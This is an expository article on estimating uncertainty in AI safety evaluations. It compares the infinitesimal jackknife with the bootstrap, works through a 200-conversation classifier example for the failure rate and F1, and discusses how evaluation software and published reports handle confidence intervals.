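# The infinitesimal jackknife as a replacement for the bootstrap in costly AI safety evaluations

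## What does a confidence bound on a safety evaluation describe?

The infinitesimal jackknife is a statistical method for estimating how uncertain a number calculated from a data set is. An analyst works out how much the number would change if one data point counted for slightly more, does this for every data point, and combines the results into a margin of error. With the better-known bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, the analyst gets a margin of error by drawing hundreds or thousands of artificial data sets from the original one and recalculating the number on each. Both methods apply to AI safety evaluations, in which researchers run an AI system through test cases to find out how often it does harm or fails to prevent it. Such tests can be expensive, so a method that needs no artificial data sets looks attractive as a replacement for the bootstrap.

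### An evaluation of 200 conversations

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, reads conversations between users and a chatbot and flags those that contain a harmful request. An evaluator runs it on 200 test conversations whose correct labels are already known, with these results:

| | Harmful request | No harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) |
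| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 128 (true negatives) |

Each conversation is an item, and for each item the evaluator stores a record, which here holds the correct label and the classifier's verdict. A metric is a number the evaluator computes from all the records. The failure rate, the share of conversations the classifier gets wrong, is 32/200, or 16%. The F1 score, which combines the classifier's success at finding harmful requests and at avoiding false alarms, is 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 12 + 20) = 0.714.

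Both metrics can also take the form of a function of item weights. Give item i a weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let s_i be 1 if the classifier got item i wrong and 0 if it got it right. Then

failure rate = Σ w_i s_i

F1 = 2T / (2T + P + M)

where T, P and M are the total weights on the true positives, the false positives and the missed harmful requests. In the ordinary calculation every weight is 1/n, here 1/200, so that T = 0.20, P = 0.06 and M = 0.10, and F1 comes to 0.40/0.56 = 0.714 as before. With equal weights the notation adds nothing. It earns its place because the bootstrap and the infinitesimal jackknife both work by changing the weights while leaving the stored records alone.

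### The population behind the items

The 16% is exact for these 200 conversations, but it becomes uncertain when the evaluator applies it to conversations outside the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of possible items. The 16% is an estimate of that population's true failure rate, which nobody observes. Another 200 conversations from the same population would probably have given a slightly different estimate.

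Few benchmark builders choose their items by random sampling. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling, with 7.0% using it exclusively. When people write items by hand, or reuse a data set because it is available, the population is all the items the same process would produce if it continued. A confidence bound accounts for chance variation in which items that process produced, but not for differences between the items it tends to produce and real use.

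The gap between the test and real-world failure rates can be larger than the bound. In the example, 60 of the 200 conversations contain a harmful request. The classifier misses a third of those 60 and wrongly flags 8.6% of the other 140, so it fails on 16% overall. If only 1% of real conversations were harmful, the same error rates would give an overall failure rate of about 8.8%, and adding more test conversations with the old mix would not reveal this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, make a related calculation and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the deployment risk they imply once real-world prevalence is taken into account.

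### Standard error, interval, bound and coverage

The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a metric over repeated draws of the evaluation data. For an average of item scores, Miller gives the textbook formula, where s̄ is the average score:

SE = √( Σ (s_i − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

When every score is 0 or 1, this is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). For the classifier it gives √(0.16 × 0.84 / 200) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 10.9% to 21.1%.

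The 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation a thousand times, each time with 200 fresh conversations from the same population, each repetition would have its own failure rate and its own interval. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 950 of the thousand. Actual coverage can differ from 95%. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes an average well when there are many items and less well when items are few or failures are rare.

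Most safety claims are that failures are infrequent, so an evaluator has little use for the lower end of the interval and can put the whole 5% allowance for error at the upper end. The one-sided upper bound is then 0.16 + 1.645 × 0.026, or 20.3%. In repeated evaluations, about one bound in twenty would fall below the true failure rate, and in those cases the evaluator would declare the system safer than it is. If a deployment rule required a failure rate under 20%, the classifier's measured 16% would meet it but its upper bound would not. If the same 16% had been measured on roughly 230 conversations, the upper bound would have met the rule too.

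### Varying items and varying answers

So far, only the choice of items has been random. The outputs of many AI systems are random too, because a language model typically samples its answer and may respond differently to the same prompt on a second run. The blog post *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment as further causes of this variation, and notes that evaluation pipelines often treat models as deterministic anyway.

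Miller separates the two by writing the score on item i as s_i = x_i + ε_i. Here x_i is the average score the model would get on that item over endless repeated answers, and ε_i is the deviation of the one answer it happened to give, with variance σ_i². The variance of the mean score is then

Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and E[σ_i²] is the average variability of answers to a single item. Adding items shrinks both terms, while averaging K answers per item divides only E[σ_i²] by K. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ_i²] is 1/6. Two answers per item then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

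The balance between item variability and answer variability differs from test to test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer variability was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the items was typically less than half of that from the answers. These figures are for the difference between two models on the same items, where much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. That variation does not cancel out in a bound on one model's failure rate.

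One stored answer per item is enough to estimate the total variance, but not to separate the part due to the choice of items from the part due to randomness in the answers. Among the 200 conversations, the classifier might be certain to fail on 32 and certain to succeed on the other 168, or it might have a 16% chance of failing on every one. Both cases could produce the same stored records, with a standard error of 2.6 points. That error would come entirely from the choice of items in the first case and entirely from randomness in the answers in the second.

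The difference matters if the benchmark is itself the whole population of interest, for example when a contract lists 200 requests that a system has to catch. Item choice then adds no variance, so Var(x) drops out of the formula and only E[σ_i²]/n remains. The 16% for the all-or-nothing classifier would be exact and need no bound, while the standard error for the uniform one would still be 2.6 points. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which concerns the fixed items, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider population. It notes that the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

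NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator, but Wang would restrict the fixed-items reading to cases such as a driving theory test with published questions or a specific open problem that someone wants solved. Wang's position seems the better default for safety work, since a decision to deploy a system concerns requests that nobody has written yet.

### The bootstrap over items

The standard error formula works for the failure rate because the failure rate is an average of item scores. F1 and many other metrics are not averages, so the formula doesn't work for them. The bootstrap handles these metrics by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from it. For the 200 conversations, the procedure is as follows.

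1. Draw one item at random from the 200, note it, put it back, and continue until there are 200 draws.
2. Count how often each item came up and divide by 200. This is the item's new weight. An item that came up twice gets 2/200, and one that never came up gets 0.
3. Recompute the metric from the stored records with the new weights.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times and take the standard deviation of the B results. That is the bootstrap standard error.

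One round might produce 43 true positives, 10 false positives, 18 false negatives and 129 true negatives, for an F1 of 0.754 instead of 0.714. On average, about 73 of the 200 conversations get no weight in a round, so the reweighting is fairly drastic. Every round reuses the classifier's stored verdicts, so the classifier is not rerun. The procedure assumes that the conversations are independent, which fails if, for instance, several are variants of one template.

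To get a 95% confidence interval, the evaluator can take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors, or sort the B bootstrap results and use the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The second method needs many more rounds, because with B = 200 only five results lie beyond each cutoff. Analysts commonly use about 2,000 rounds.

Because the draws are random, two analysts with the same records will get slightly different standard errors. When the B results roughly follow a normal distribution, the relative size of this Monte Carlo error is about 1/√(2B), or 10% for B = 50 and 5% for B = 200. For the failure rate, a typical run would give a standard error between 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points with 50 rounds, and between 2.5 and 2.7 with 200. Extra rounds bring the result closer to what endless resampling of these 200 conversations would give. They add no information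 about the population, so a standard error from an unlucky or very small sample stays wrong however large B becomes. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* against using bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

With unlimited resamples, the bootstrap standard error of the failure rate would equal √(0.16 × 0.84 / 200). Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, although it is common in evaluation software, and would keep it for complicated metrics and sampling schemes. The infinitesimal jackknife provides closed-form standard errors for many of those metrics too.

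### Why evaluators want bounds, and how often they give them

A reader needs some measure of a score's margin of error to tell whether a system is safely below a limit or has reached it. In evaluations of chemical and biological risk, the limit is often the performance of human experts, because scoring below them gives some grounds for ruling out a dangerous capability. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with expert scores. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

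Published benchmarks seldom report a confidence bound. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Safety benchmarks do not seem much better. Yu and colleagues examined 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on a proportion calculated from yes-or-no outcomes, for which the standard error takes one line of arithmetic. These benchmarks typically gave point estimates without confidence intervals, although 94% acknowledged uncertainty somewhere, mostly in a disclaimer.

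Developers' own reports do not consistently give labelled confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, all of which included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Google DeepMind's report gave labelled confidence intervals for its results on the test, but OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did not.

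Error bars have become more common since, though their meaning is often unclear. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at recent charts from AI companies and found that most bars showed one standard error on each side, which corresponds to about 68% coverage, and that many had no clear label. The exception was a chart with labelled 95% intervals by METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently. A bar of one standard error would show the example classifier's failure rate as 13.4% to 18.6%, which is below a 20% limit, even though the 95% upper bound is above it. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Read literally, this means resampling the answers to each item while keeping the items fixed, which would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

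Official guidance is recent, and some of it is still in draft. Arawjo's paper cites proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute that ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals, but finds little advice anywhere on which method to use for small samples. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on one such draft until the end of March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

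## How does the infinitesimal jackknife get an interval from one evaluation?

The bootstrap finds a standard error by randomly reweighting the items thousands of times and recording how much the metric changes. The infinitesimal jackknife instead uses derivatives to calculate how the metric responds to small changes in the weights. It combines these derivatives with the known variances of the random weights to get a standard error from one pass over the stored records.

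### From weights to a variance

Write w for the list of item weights and T(w) for the metric calculated with them. The ordinary metric is T at equal weights. Suppose an analyst moves a small amount of weight ε towards item i and takes it from all the items in proportion. Item i then has weight (1 − ε)/n + ε, and every other item has (1 − ε)/n. The influence value U_i is the rate at which the metric changes as this move begins:

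U_i = limit, as ε → 0, of [T(weights after the move) − T(equal weights)] / ε

Extra weight on item i raises the metric if U_i is positive and lowers it if U_i is negative. The influence values add up to zero because moving the weights equally towards every item leaves them unchanged.

Near equal weights, a smooth metric is almost a linear function of the weights:

T(w) ≈ T(equal weights) + Σ (w_i − 1/n) U_i

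We can picture T as a curved surface above the space of possible weights, and the right-hand side as the plane that touches it at equal weights. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker, 2022) presents the method in this form, which goes back to Efron.

It remains to work out how much the plane's height varies when the weights are random. In a bootstrap round, the number of times item i comes up has a variance of 1 − 1/n. The counts of two different items have a covariance of −1/n, since a draw that lands on one item cannot land on the other. Dividing the counts by n turns them into weights and divides these variances and covariances by n². Adding everything up gives

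Var ≈ (1/n²) Σ U_i² − (1/n³) (Σ U_i)²

The influence values sum to zero, so the second term vanishes and leaves the formula for the infinitesimal jackknife:

Var = (1/n²) Σ U_i²

SE = √Var

95% interval = T ± 1.96 SE

If T were exactly linear in the weights, this would be the variance that a bootstrap with endless rounds gives.

An evaluator wants to know how T would vary over fresh items from the population, which the bootstrap only approximates. Jaeckel (1972) derived the same formula in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* without the bootstrap, which did not yet exist. Each item drawn from the population shifts the metric from its true value by about 1/n times that item's influence. The n shifts are independent, so the variance of their sum is the population's average squared influence divided by n. The population influences are unknown, so the analyst substitutes the U_i from the sample.

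The derivation therefore contains two approximations, and *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Peng, Mentch and Stefanski, 2021) distinguishes them. The first treats the metric as linear in the weights, and the second uses the sample in place of the population when taking derivatives. A bootstrap avoids the first approximation because it recomputes the metric exactly in every round, but it also uses the sample in place of the population. Jaeckel proved that both errors become negligible as the number of items grows, first for data with a finite number of equally likely values and then, under smoothness conditions, for other kinds of data.

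### The failure rate

For a plain average, T(w) = Σ w_i s_i. Moving weight ε towards item i changes the average from s̄ to (1 − ε)s̄ + ε s_i, so

U_i = s_i − s̄

Var = (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)²

An average is linear in the weights, so the linear approximation is exact and the infinitesimal jackknife gives the same variance as the ideal bootstrap. The example classifier got 32 of its 200 conversations wrong, so U_i is 0.84 for each error and −0.16 for each correct verdict. The squares sum to 26.88, so the standard error is √26.88 / 200 ≈ 0.0259.

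Miller's textbook formula divides by n(n − 1) where this one divides by n². Multiplying this formula's variance by n/(n − 1) gives Miller's, and for the failure rate it raises the standard error from 0.0259 to 0.0260. The correction is needed because the scores lie closer to their own average than to the true one, which makes the uncorrected variance slightly too small on average. It changes the standard error by a quarter of a percent with 200 items and by about 5% with 10. Jaeckel admitted choosing the constants in the memo's formulas somewhat arbitrarily, so the correction doesn't conflict with the theory. It is easy to apply and, for an average, removes the bias in the variance, so an evaluator may as well use it.

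### F1 on the 200 conversations

To apply the method to F1, let a be the total weight on the true positives and b the total weight on the classifier's errors, meaning false positives and missed harmful requests together. Then

F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

with a = 0.20 and b = 0.16 at equal weights, which gives 0.40/0.56 = 0.714. Differentiating with respect to a and b gives the influence values:

U for a true positive = 2b / (2a + b)² = 0.32 / 0.3136 = 1.020

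U for an error = −2a / (2a + b)² = −0.40 / 0.3136 = −1.276

True negatives do not appear in F1, so their influence is 0. All items with the same outcome have the same influence, and a table with four rows holds the whole calculation:

| Outcome | Items | U_i | Items × U_i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 40 | 1.020 | 41.65 |
| False positive | 12 | −1.276 | 19.52 |
| Missed harmful request | 20 | −1.276 | 32.54 |
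| True negative | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 93.71 |

The variance is 93.71 / 200² = 0.00234 and the standard error is 0.048. The 95% interval is 0.714 ± 1.96 × 0.048, or 0.619 to 0.809. A safety claim would rest on the lower end, since a low F1 is the bad outcome here. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.714 − 1.645 × 0.048 = 0.635.

An evaluator can also use the influence values to see where the uncertainty comes from. Dividing them by n gives roughly the effect of one more item. Another true positive would raise F1 by about 0.005, and another error would lower it by about 0.006. The 32 errors account for 56% of the variance and the 40 true positives for the rest. Adding a thousand harmless conversations, all handled correctly by the classifier, would sharply lower the failure rate but leave F1 and its standard error unchanged. To narrow this interval, the evaluator needs more conversations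 that contain harmful requests or that the classifier is likely to flag.

The infinitesimal jackknife gives nearly the same results as a bootstrap of this table. The bootstrap round described earlier, with 43 true positives and 28 errors, had an F1 of 0.754, and the linear approximation gives 0.714 + (3 × 1.020 + 4 × 1.276)/200 = 0.755. With infinitely many rounds, the bootstrap standard error would be 0.0490, about 1% more than the 0.0484 from the infinitesimal jackknife. A bootstrap of 2,000 rounds has a typical Monte Carlo error of 1.6%, so two analysts who ran it with different random seeds would often get standard errors that differ by more than 1%.

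The percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap results, would be about 0.61 to 0.80. It is almost as wide as the closed-form interval but slightly lower, because F1 falls faster when the classifier does worse than it rises when the classifier does better. An interval of the form T ± 1.96 SE cannot reflect this because it is always symmetric around T. In this example, the endpoints of the two intervals differ by less than 0.01.

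### Getting the influence values

Differentiating by hand, as in the F1 calculation, works well for metrics that are short formulas in a few totals. The ordinary partial derivative is easy to mistake for U_i, but it measures the effect of adding weight to an item, while U_i measures the effect of moving weight towards the item with the total staying at 1. For the failure rate Σ w_i s_i, the partial derivative is s_i and U_i is s_i − s̄. Squaring and adding the s_i would give the example a standard error of 0.028 instead of 0.026. Jaeckel avoided the problem by writing every metric so that multiplying all the weights by a constant has no effect, for instance Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i for the average. F1 already has this property because the constant cancels in the fraction. For a metric without it, the analyst subtracts the average of the partial derivatives from each one.

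Automatic differentiation calculates the derivatives of metrics that would be too tedious to differentiate by hand. The analyst writes the metric as a program that takes the weights as input, and software applies the chain rule to each step. A single backward pass returns the partial derivatives for all n items. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, argue that the difficulty of calculating derivatives was one reason statisticians long preferred the ordinary jackknife, and that automatic differentiation removes this difficulty. The program has to use the weights in every step where the original used counts. If it first discards some items or sorts them into a fixed order, the derivatives may miss part of the metric's response to the weights.

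An analyst who can compute the metric but not its derivatives can estimate them numerically. For each item, the analyst moves a small amount of weight, ε, towards it, recomputes the metric, subtracts the original value and divides by ε. In the F1 example, ε = 0.001 gives 1.018 for a true positive, against the exact 1.020. Moving the weight in both directions and averaging the two slopes gives 1.020. Shrinking ε also reduces the error, but only until rounding error becomes large relative to the change in the metric.

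The numerical method recomputes the metric once or twice per item, so an evaluation with 10,000 items needs more recomputations than a 2,000-round bootstrap. Grouping items with identical records can greatly reduce this number, because their influence values are also identical. F1, for example, needs only one calculation for each of the four outcomes. The numerical method is also a good check on the other two methods. With any of the three methods, the influence values should sum to zero, and the metric must have a derivative at equal weights, which a median or a worst-case score may lack.

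### Where the method came from

The ordinary jackknife came first. Maurice Quenouille developed it from 1949 as a way of reducing bias, and John Tukey extended it in 1958 and gave it its name, after the folding knife that does many jobs roughly. The analyst leaves out one item, recomputes the metric on the other n − 1, and repeats this for every item. If T_(i) is the metric without item i and T_(·) is the average of all n such values, the variance estimate is

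Var = ((n − 1)/n) Σ (T_(i) − T_(·))²

Jaeckel noticed that leaving an item out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In a 1972 internal memorandum at Bell Laboratories, Jaeckel proposed giving the item only slightly less weight than the others and letting the difference shrink to zero, which turns the differences in the jackknife formula into derivatives. "Infinitesimal" refers to this shrinking change in weight. In *Bootstrap Methods*, Efron (1979) described the jackknife as a linear approximation to the bootstrap. One of the paper's three methods for calculating a bootstrap distribution uses a linear expansion, which Efron noted is closely related to Jaeckel's work. The tangent plane comes from *The jackknife, the bootstrap and other resampling plans* (Efron, 1982).

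In the F1 example, the ordinary and infinitesimal jackknives give nearly the same standard error. Removing a true positive lowers F1 from 0.714 to 78/110 = 0.709, removing an error raises it to 80/111 = 0.721, and removing a true negative doesn't change it. From these values, the ordinary jackknife formula gives a standard error of 0.0489, compared with 0.0484 from the infinitesimal jackknife and 0.0490 from the bootstrap. *The Jackknife*, a set of lecture slides by Breheny, relates the two jackknives exactly by treating the removal of an item as a numerical derivative with the fairly coarse step ε = −1/(n − 1).

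Gottlieb (2003), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of the Jackknife and Infinitesimal Jackknife Variance Estimators*, proved that the two variance estimates agree in large samples when the metric is a smooth function of an average. They can differ in small samples. Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, showed that the ordinary, leave-one-out jackknife tends to overestimate the variance. An overestimate is usually safer for a safety claim, so the ordinary jackknife has some appeal when recalculating the metric takes little compute. Jaeckel thought the choice would probably depend on which version is easier to compute.

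Jaeckel's memo contains two further results that are useful in evaluations. One is a formula for the covariance of two metrics calculated from the same items:

Cov = (1/n²) Σ U_i V_i

where V_i is the influence of item i on the second metric. In the example, the covariance of F1 and the failure rate is −0.0010, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.81. The formula also covers the comparison of two classifiers on the same conversations. The analyst subtracts one classifier's influence values from the other's, item by item, and puts the differences into the variance formula. The standard error that comes out allows for the fact that both classifiers may find the same conversations hard.

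The other result is an estimate of bias, which is how far a metric comes out too high or too low on average. It equals the sum of the metric's second derivatives with respect to each item's weight, divided by 2n². For F1 in the example it is −0.0018, so samples like this one give an F1 about 0.002 lower than the population's on average. That is small enough to ignore next to a standard error of 0.048. The estimate is more useful as a warning, because if it were a large fraction of the standard error, the metric would be too curved for the linear approximation to be very reliable.

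### The delta method and influence functions

The delta method is an older way of getting the variance of a function of averages. F1 is such a function, because a and b are the shares of items that are true positives and errors. Under random sampling, the variance of a is 0.20 × 0.80 / 200 = 0.000800, the variance of b is 0.16 × 0.84 / 200 = 0.000672, and their covariance is −0.20 × 0.16 / 200 = −0.000160. The delta method multiplies each of these by the matching derivatives of F1 and adds the results:

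Var = 1.020² × 0.000800 + 1.276² × 0.000672 + 2 × 1.020 × (−1.276) × (−0.000160) = 0.00234

This variance is the same as before, apart from rounding. The delta method uses a few averages and the covariances between them, whereas the infinitesimal jackknife uses one number per item, which accounts for the covariances without writing them out. This is convenient for F1, and much more so for a metric built from a dozen totals.

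Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate a few outliers. In 1968 Frank Hampel defined an "influence curve", which gives the effect on a statistic of adding a small mass of data at any chosen point. The definition refers to the whole population, so the true curve is unknown in practice. Jaeckel pointed out that U_i is an estimate of the curve's height at item i. Anyone who squares and averages "empirical influence values" is therefore calculating the infinitesimal jackknife variance. Peng and colleagues describe the infinitesimal jackknife, influence curves and the delta method as three approaches with different motivations that lead to the same estimator.

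The chain rule also applies when an evaluator reports a smooth function h of a metric, such as its logarithm. The new influence values are the old ones multiplied by the derivative of h. Jaeckel checked that this gives the same variance as the usual Taylor-series calculation.

### How far the linear approximation can be wrong

Jaeckel's theorems concern what happens as the number of items grows without limit, and they give no figure for the error in a particular data set. Giordano and colleagues proved a bound that an analyst can, in principle, calculate from the data at hand. They consider any quantity θ that solves an equation of the form

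Σ w_i g_i(θ) = 0

where g_i is item i's contribution. In a fitted statistical model, g_i is usually the gradient of the loss on item i. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ is then the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

F1 also fits this form, although it involves no model fitting. Rearranging F1 = 2a/(2a + b) gives a(2θ − 2) + bθ = 0, so g_i is 2θ − 2 for a true positive, θ for an error and 0 for a true negative. The counterpart of the Hessian is H = 2a + b = 0.56. The influence values are U_i = −g_i/H, which again gives 1.020 for a true positive and −1.276 for an error.

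The theorem compares the exact solution of the reweighted equation with its linear approximation, for a given set of new weights. Its main conditions are that each g_i has a continuous derivative and that the Hessian is bounded away from singular and changes gradually with θ. The average squared sizes of the gradients and their derivatives must also be bounded, but a few items may have very large gradients, which earlier theory for such estimators often ruled out.

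The error then depends on a quantity δ. It is the largest amount by which the new weights shift the weighted average of the g_i, or of their derivatives, at any permitted value of θ. If δ is small enough,

distance between the two answers ≤ 2 C² K δ²

Here C is a limit on the size of the inverse Hessian, and K is a constant that grows with the number of parameters and with how quickly the Hessian changes. For F1, C is 1/0.56 = 1.79, and K is 1 because H does not depend on θ. The bound is 6.4δ², and it holds for δ up to 0.28. The table shows the bound for three sets of weights, with θ allowed to range from 0 to 1.

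| New weights | Exact F1 | Linear approximation | Error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 true positives, 36 errors, 129 true negatives | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 30 true positives, 40 errors, 130 true negatives | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.012 | 0.064 |
| All weight on one false positive | 0 | −0.561 | 0.561 | none (δ = 0.84) |

The second row changes the weights twice as much as the first, and the error is about four times as large, as expected for a second-order error. In both rows the bound is about five times the actual error, which is normal for a guarantee that has to cover the worst case. In the third row, the linear approximation gives a negative F1, which is impossible. Giordano and colleagues use a similar example, with all the weight on the item that has the largest gradient, to show that no linear approximation can work for every possible set of weights.

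Bootstrap weights are far less extreme than that. As the number of items n grows, the shift δ in a typical round shrinks like 1/√n, so the approximation error shrinks like 1/n. The standard error shrinks only like 1/√n. With four times as many items, the standard error halves and the approximation error falls to a quarter, so the approximation error halves relative to the standard error.

The theorem bounds the distance between the linear approximation and the exact answer for the same reweighted records, but not the distance between either of them and the true population value. If the 200 conversations happened to be unusually easy, the linear approximation could match the exact reweighted F1 to four decimal places while both were far too high. Giordano and colleagues regard this narrow scope as a strength, because convergence to a population value needs stronger assumptions and because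 the constants in their bound can be calculated. However, a confidence bound on a safety metric is meant to bound the population value. The theorem can support using the closed-form calculation in place of exact reweighting, but the evaluator still has to rely on random sampling and Jaeckel's large-sample results to draw conclusions about the population.

The linear approximation has another drawback. For some metrics, the bootstrap distribution approaches the true sampling distribution faster than a normal curve does, because it captures skewness. Giordano and colleagues point out that a first-order approximation loses this advantage and that recovering it would require higher-order terms. The shift between the two F1 intervals is a mild example of this loss.

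Linearisation error can also be noticeable. *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (Krishna, 2026) used a linear approximation over source documents to forecast how much two text predictors would disagree if each learned from its own sample of documents. In a controlled experiment with known population values, and therefore no estimation error, the linear forecasts were 3% to 12% too high. The predictors divide by counts that are often very small, which makes them more curved than F1 on 200 items. With plenty of documents to estimate from, a bias-corrected bootstrap that rebuilt the predictor in each round gave the best forecasts. With fewer documents, estimation error mattered more than linearisation error.

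### The same calculation under other names

As of December 2026, published safety evaluations do not seem to use the name "infinitesimal jackknife" for their intervals, but the calculation is common. Miller's standard error for an average score is the infinitesimal jackknife with the n/(n − 1) correction. Miller also recommends "clustered" standard errors for related items, which are calculated by summing the influence values within each group before squaring. The "sandwich" or "robust" standard errors in regression software are the infinitesimal jackknife for fitted models.

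Recent evaluation tools and papers follow the same pattern. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that takes a table of item scores and returns confidence intervals and significance tests, building on Miller's clustered standard errors. Its stated contribution is the first convenient implementation of existing statistics. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) reports intervals from "delta-method influence values" in an experiment on the MATH-500 problems. That phrase is about as close as this literature comes to the older name, "infinitesimal jackknife".

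Some papers use influence functions to justify a bootstrap instead of replacing it. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) tests whether vision-language models really read the patterns in stock-price charts. It treats each metric as a function of the data that has an influence function, argues from this that the metrics are approximately normal in large samples, and then calculates the intervals by resampling blocks of related charts. It could have computed standard errors directly from the influence functions by summing their values within each block.

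Alignment papers often use both resampling and formulas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 2,000 bootstrap resamples for a model's accuracy on a test of constitutional principles. It resamples prompts within each benchmark for the model's attack success rate, and uses ±1.96 standard errors from a formula for capability scores. Accuracy is an average over items, and the attack success rate is an average of the rates on several benchmarks. Both are linear in the item weights within each benchmark, so a formula would give the same standard error as the ideal bootstrap without resampling. The bootstrap's percentile intervals could still differ slightly in shape from the formula's intervals, as they did for F1.

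Because the method has several names, an evaluator who searches for "infinitesimal jackknife" will find theory and work on random forests (models that average many decision trees), but little about test sets. More relevant guidance and code appear under "delta method", "influence function", "linearisation", "clustered standard errors" and "robust standard errors". Before relying on any of this code, the evaluator can check that its standard error for a simple metric matches √(Σ U_i²)/n, with or without the n/(n − 1) correction. The F1 table is small enough to serve as a test case, and the standard error of F1 should be 0.048, or 0.049 with the correction.

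## When does a resample require running the AI model again?

The infinitesimal jackknife works without resampling, but it saves model runs only if each bootstrap round would have to rerun the AI model. A round may only recompute a metric from stored scores, which usually takes a fraction of a second. It may refit a statistical model to stored records, such as ratings estimated from pairwise comparisons, which can take seconds to hours. Or it may rerun the AI model, which costs about as much as the original evaluation.

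### Recomputing from stored scores

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, cite a price of $9,337 in API credits (the developer's charge for querying its model) for one evaluation on HELM, a large suite of language-model benchmarks. They add that cost is a particular problem for tasks that involve many turns, tool use, or grading by doctors and lawyers.

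Once the scores are stored, 10,000 bootstrap rounds over 10,000 items take about a hundred million random draws and additions. A laptop does this in seconds, using well under a cent of electricity. F1 takes even less computation, because each round only draws the four outcome counts. If every round required rerunning HELM, 10,000 rounds would cost $93 million and even 200 would cost $1.9 million. The infinitesimal jackknife would save that money only if the evaluator needed to rerun the model, which isn't necessary when the model and prompts are fixed and the scores are stored. This is also true when a second AI model grades the answers, because its grades are stored too.

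The infinitesimal jackknife can still save computing time when a metric is slow to calculate. If each calculation takes 0.1 seconds, 100,000 bootstrap rounds take nearly three hours on one processor core. But 2,000 rounds take just over three minutes, which is short compared with most evaluations.

### What evaluation software does

Common evaluation tools already work from stored scores. For example, lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks, uses the closed-form standard error for an average and, according to its *Metrics* page, bootstraps every other metric. It runs 100,000 bootstrap rounds by default (*Entry Points* page) and can save each item's output for later analysis. That many rounds reduce the Monte Carlo error to about 0.2%, far below any uncertainty that matters, and are practical only because the model doesn't have to run again. In a code comment,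 the programmer notes that the bootstrap standard error lacks the n/(n − 1) correction and that they could not justify adding it.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), relies more on formulas. Most of its scorers report accuracy and a standard error by default, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists an optional bootstrap standard error for the average, which uses 1,000 rounds by default. Inspect also offers confidence intervals from formulas, including one designed for yes-or-no scores.

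The library *evalci* bootstraps continuous scores and the differences between two models without querying any model. It uses formulas for yes-or-no scores. For continuous scores, it calls the bootstrap function of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. That function runs 9,999 rounds by default, according to SciPy's version 1.7.0 documentation.

When resampling doesn't require running the model again, the choice between a formula and a bootstrap depends on convenience and the quality of the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for averages. Engineers at Indeed, a job-search company, reply that "unnecessary does not mean inappropriate". They find both approaches useful, but would choose the bootstrap if they could have only one, because it works for a new metric, or for several answers per item, without a new derivation. In their simulations, the two approaches gave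 almost identical intervals for accuracy.

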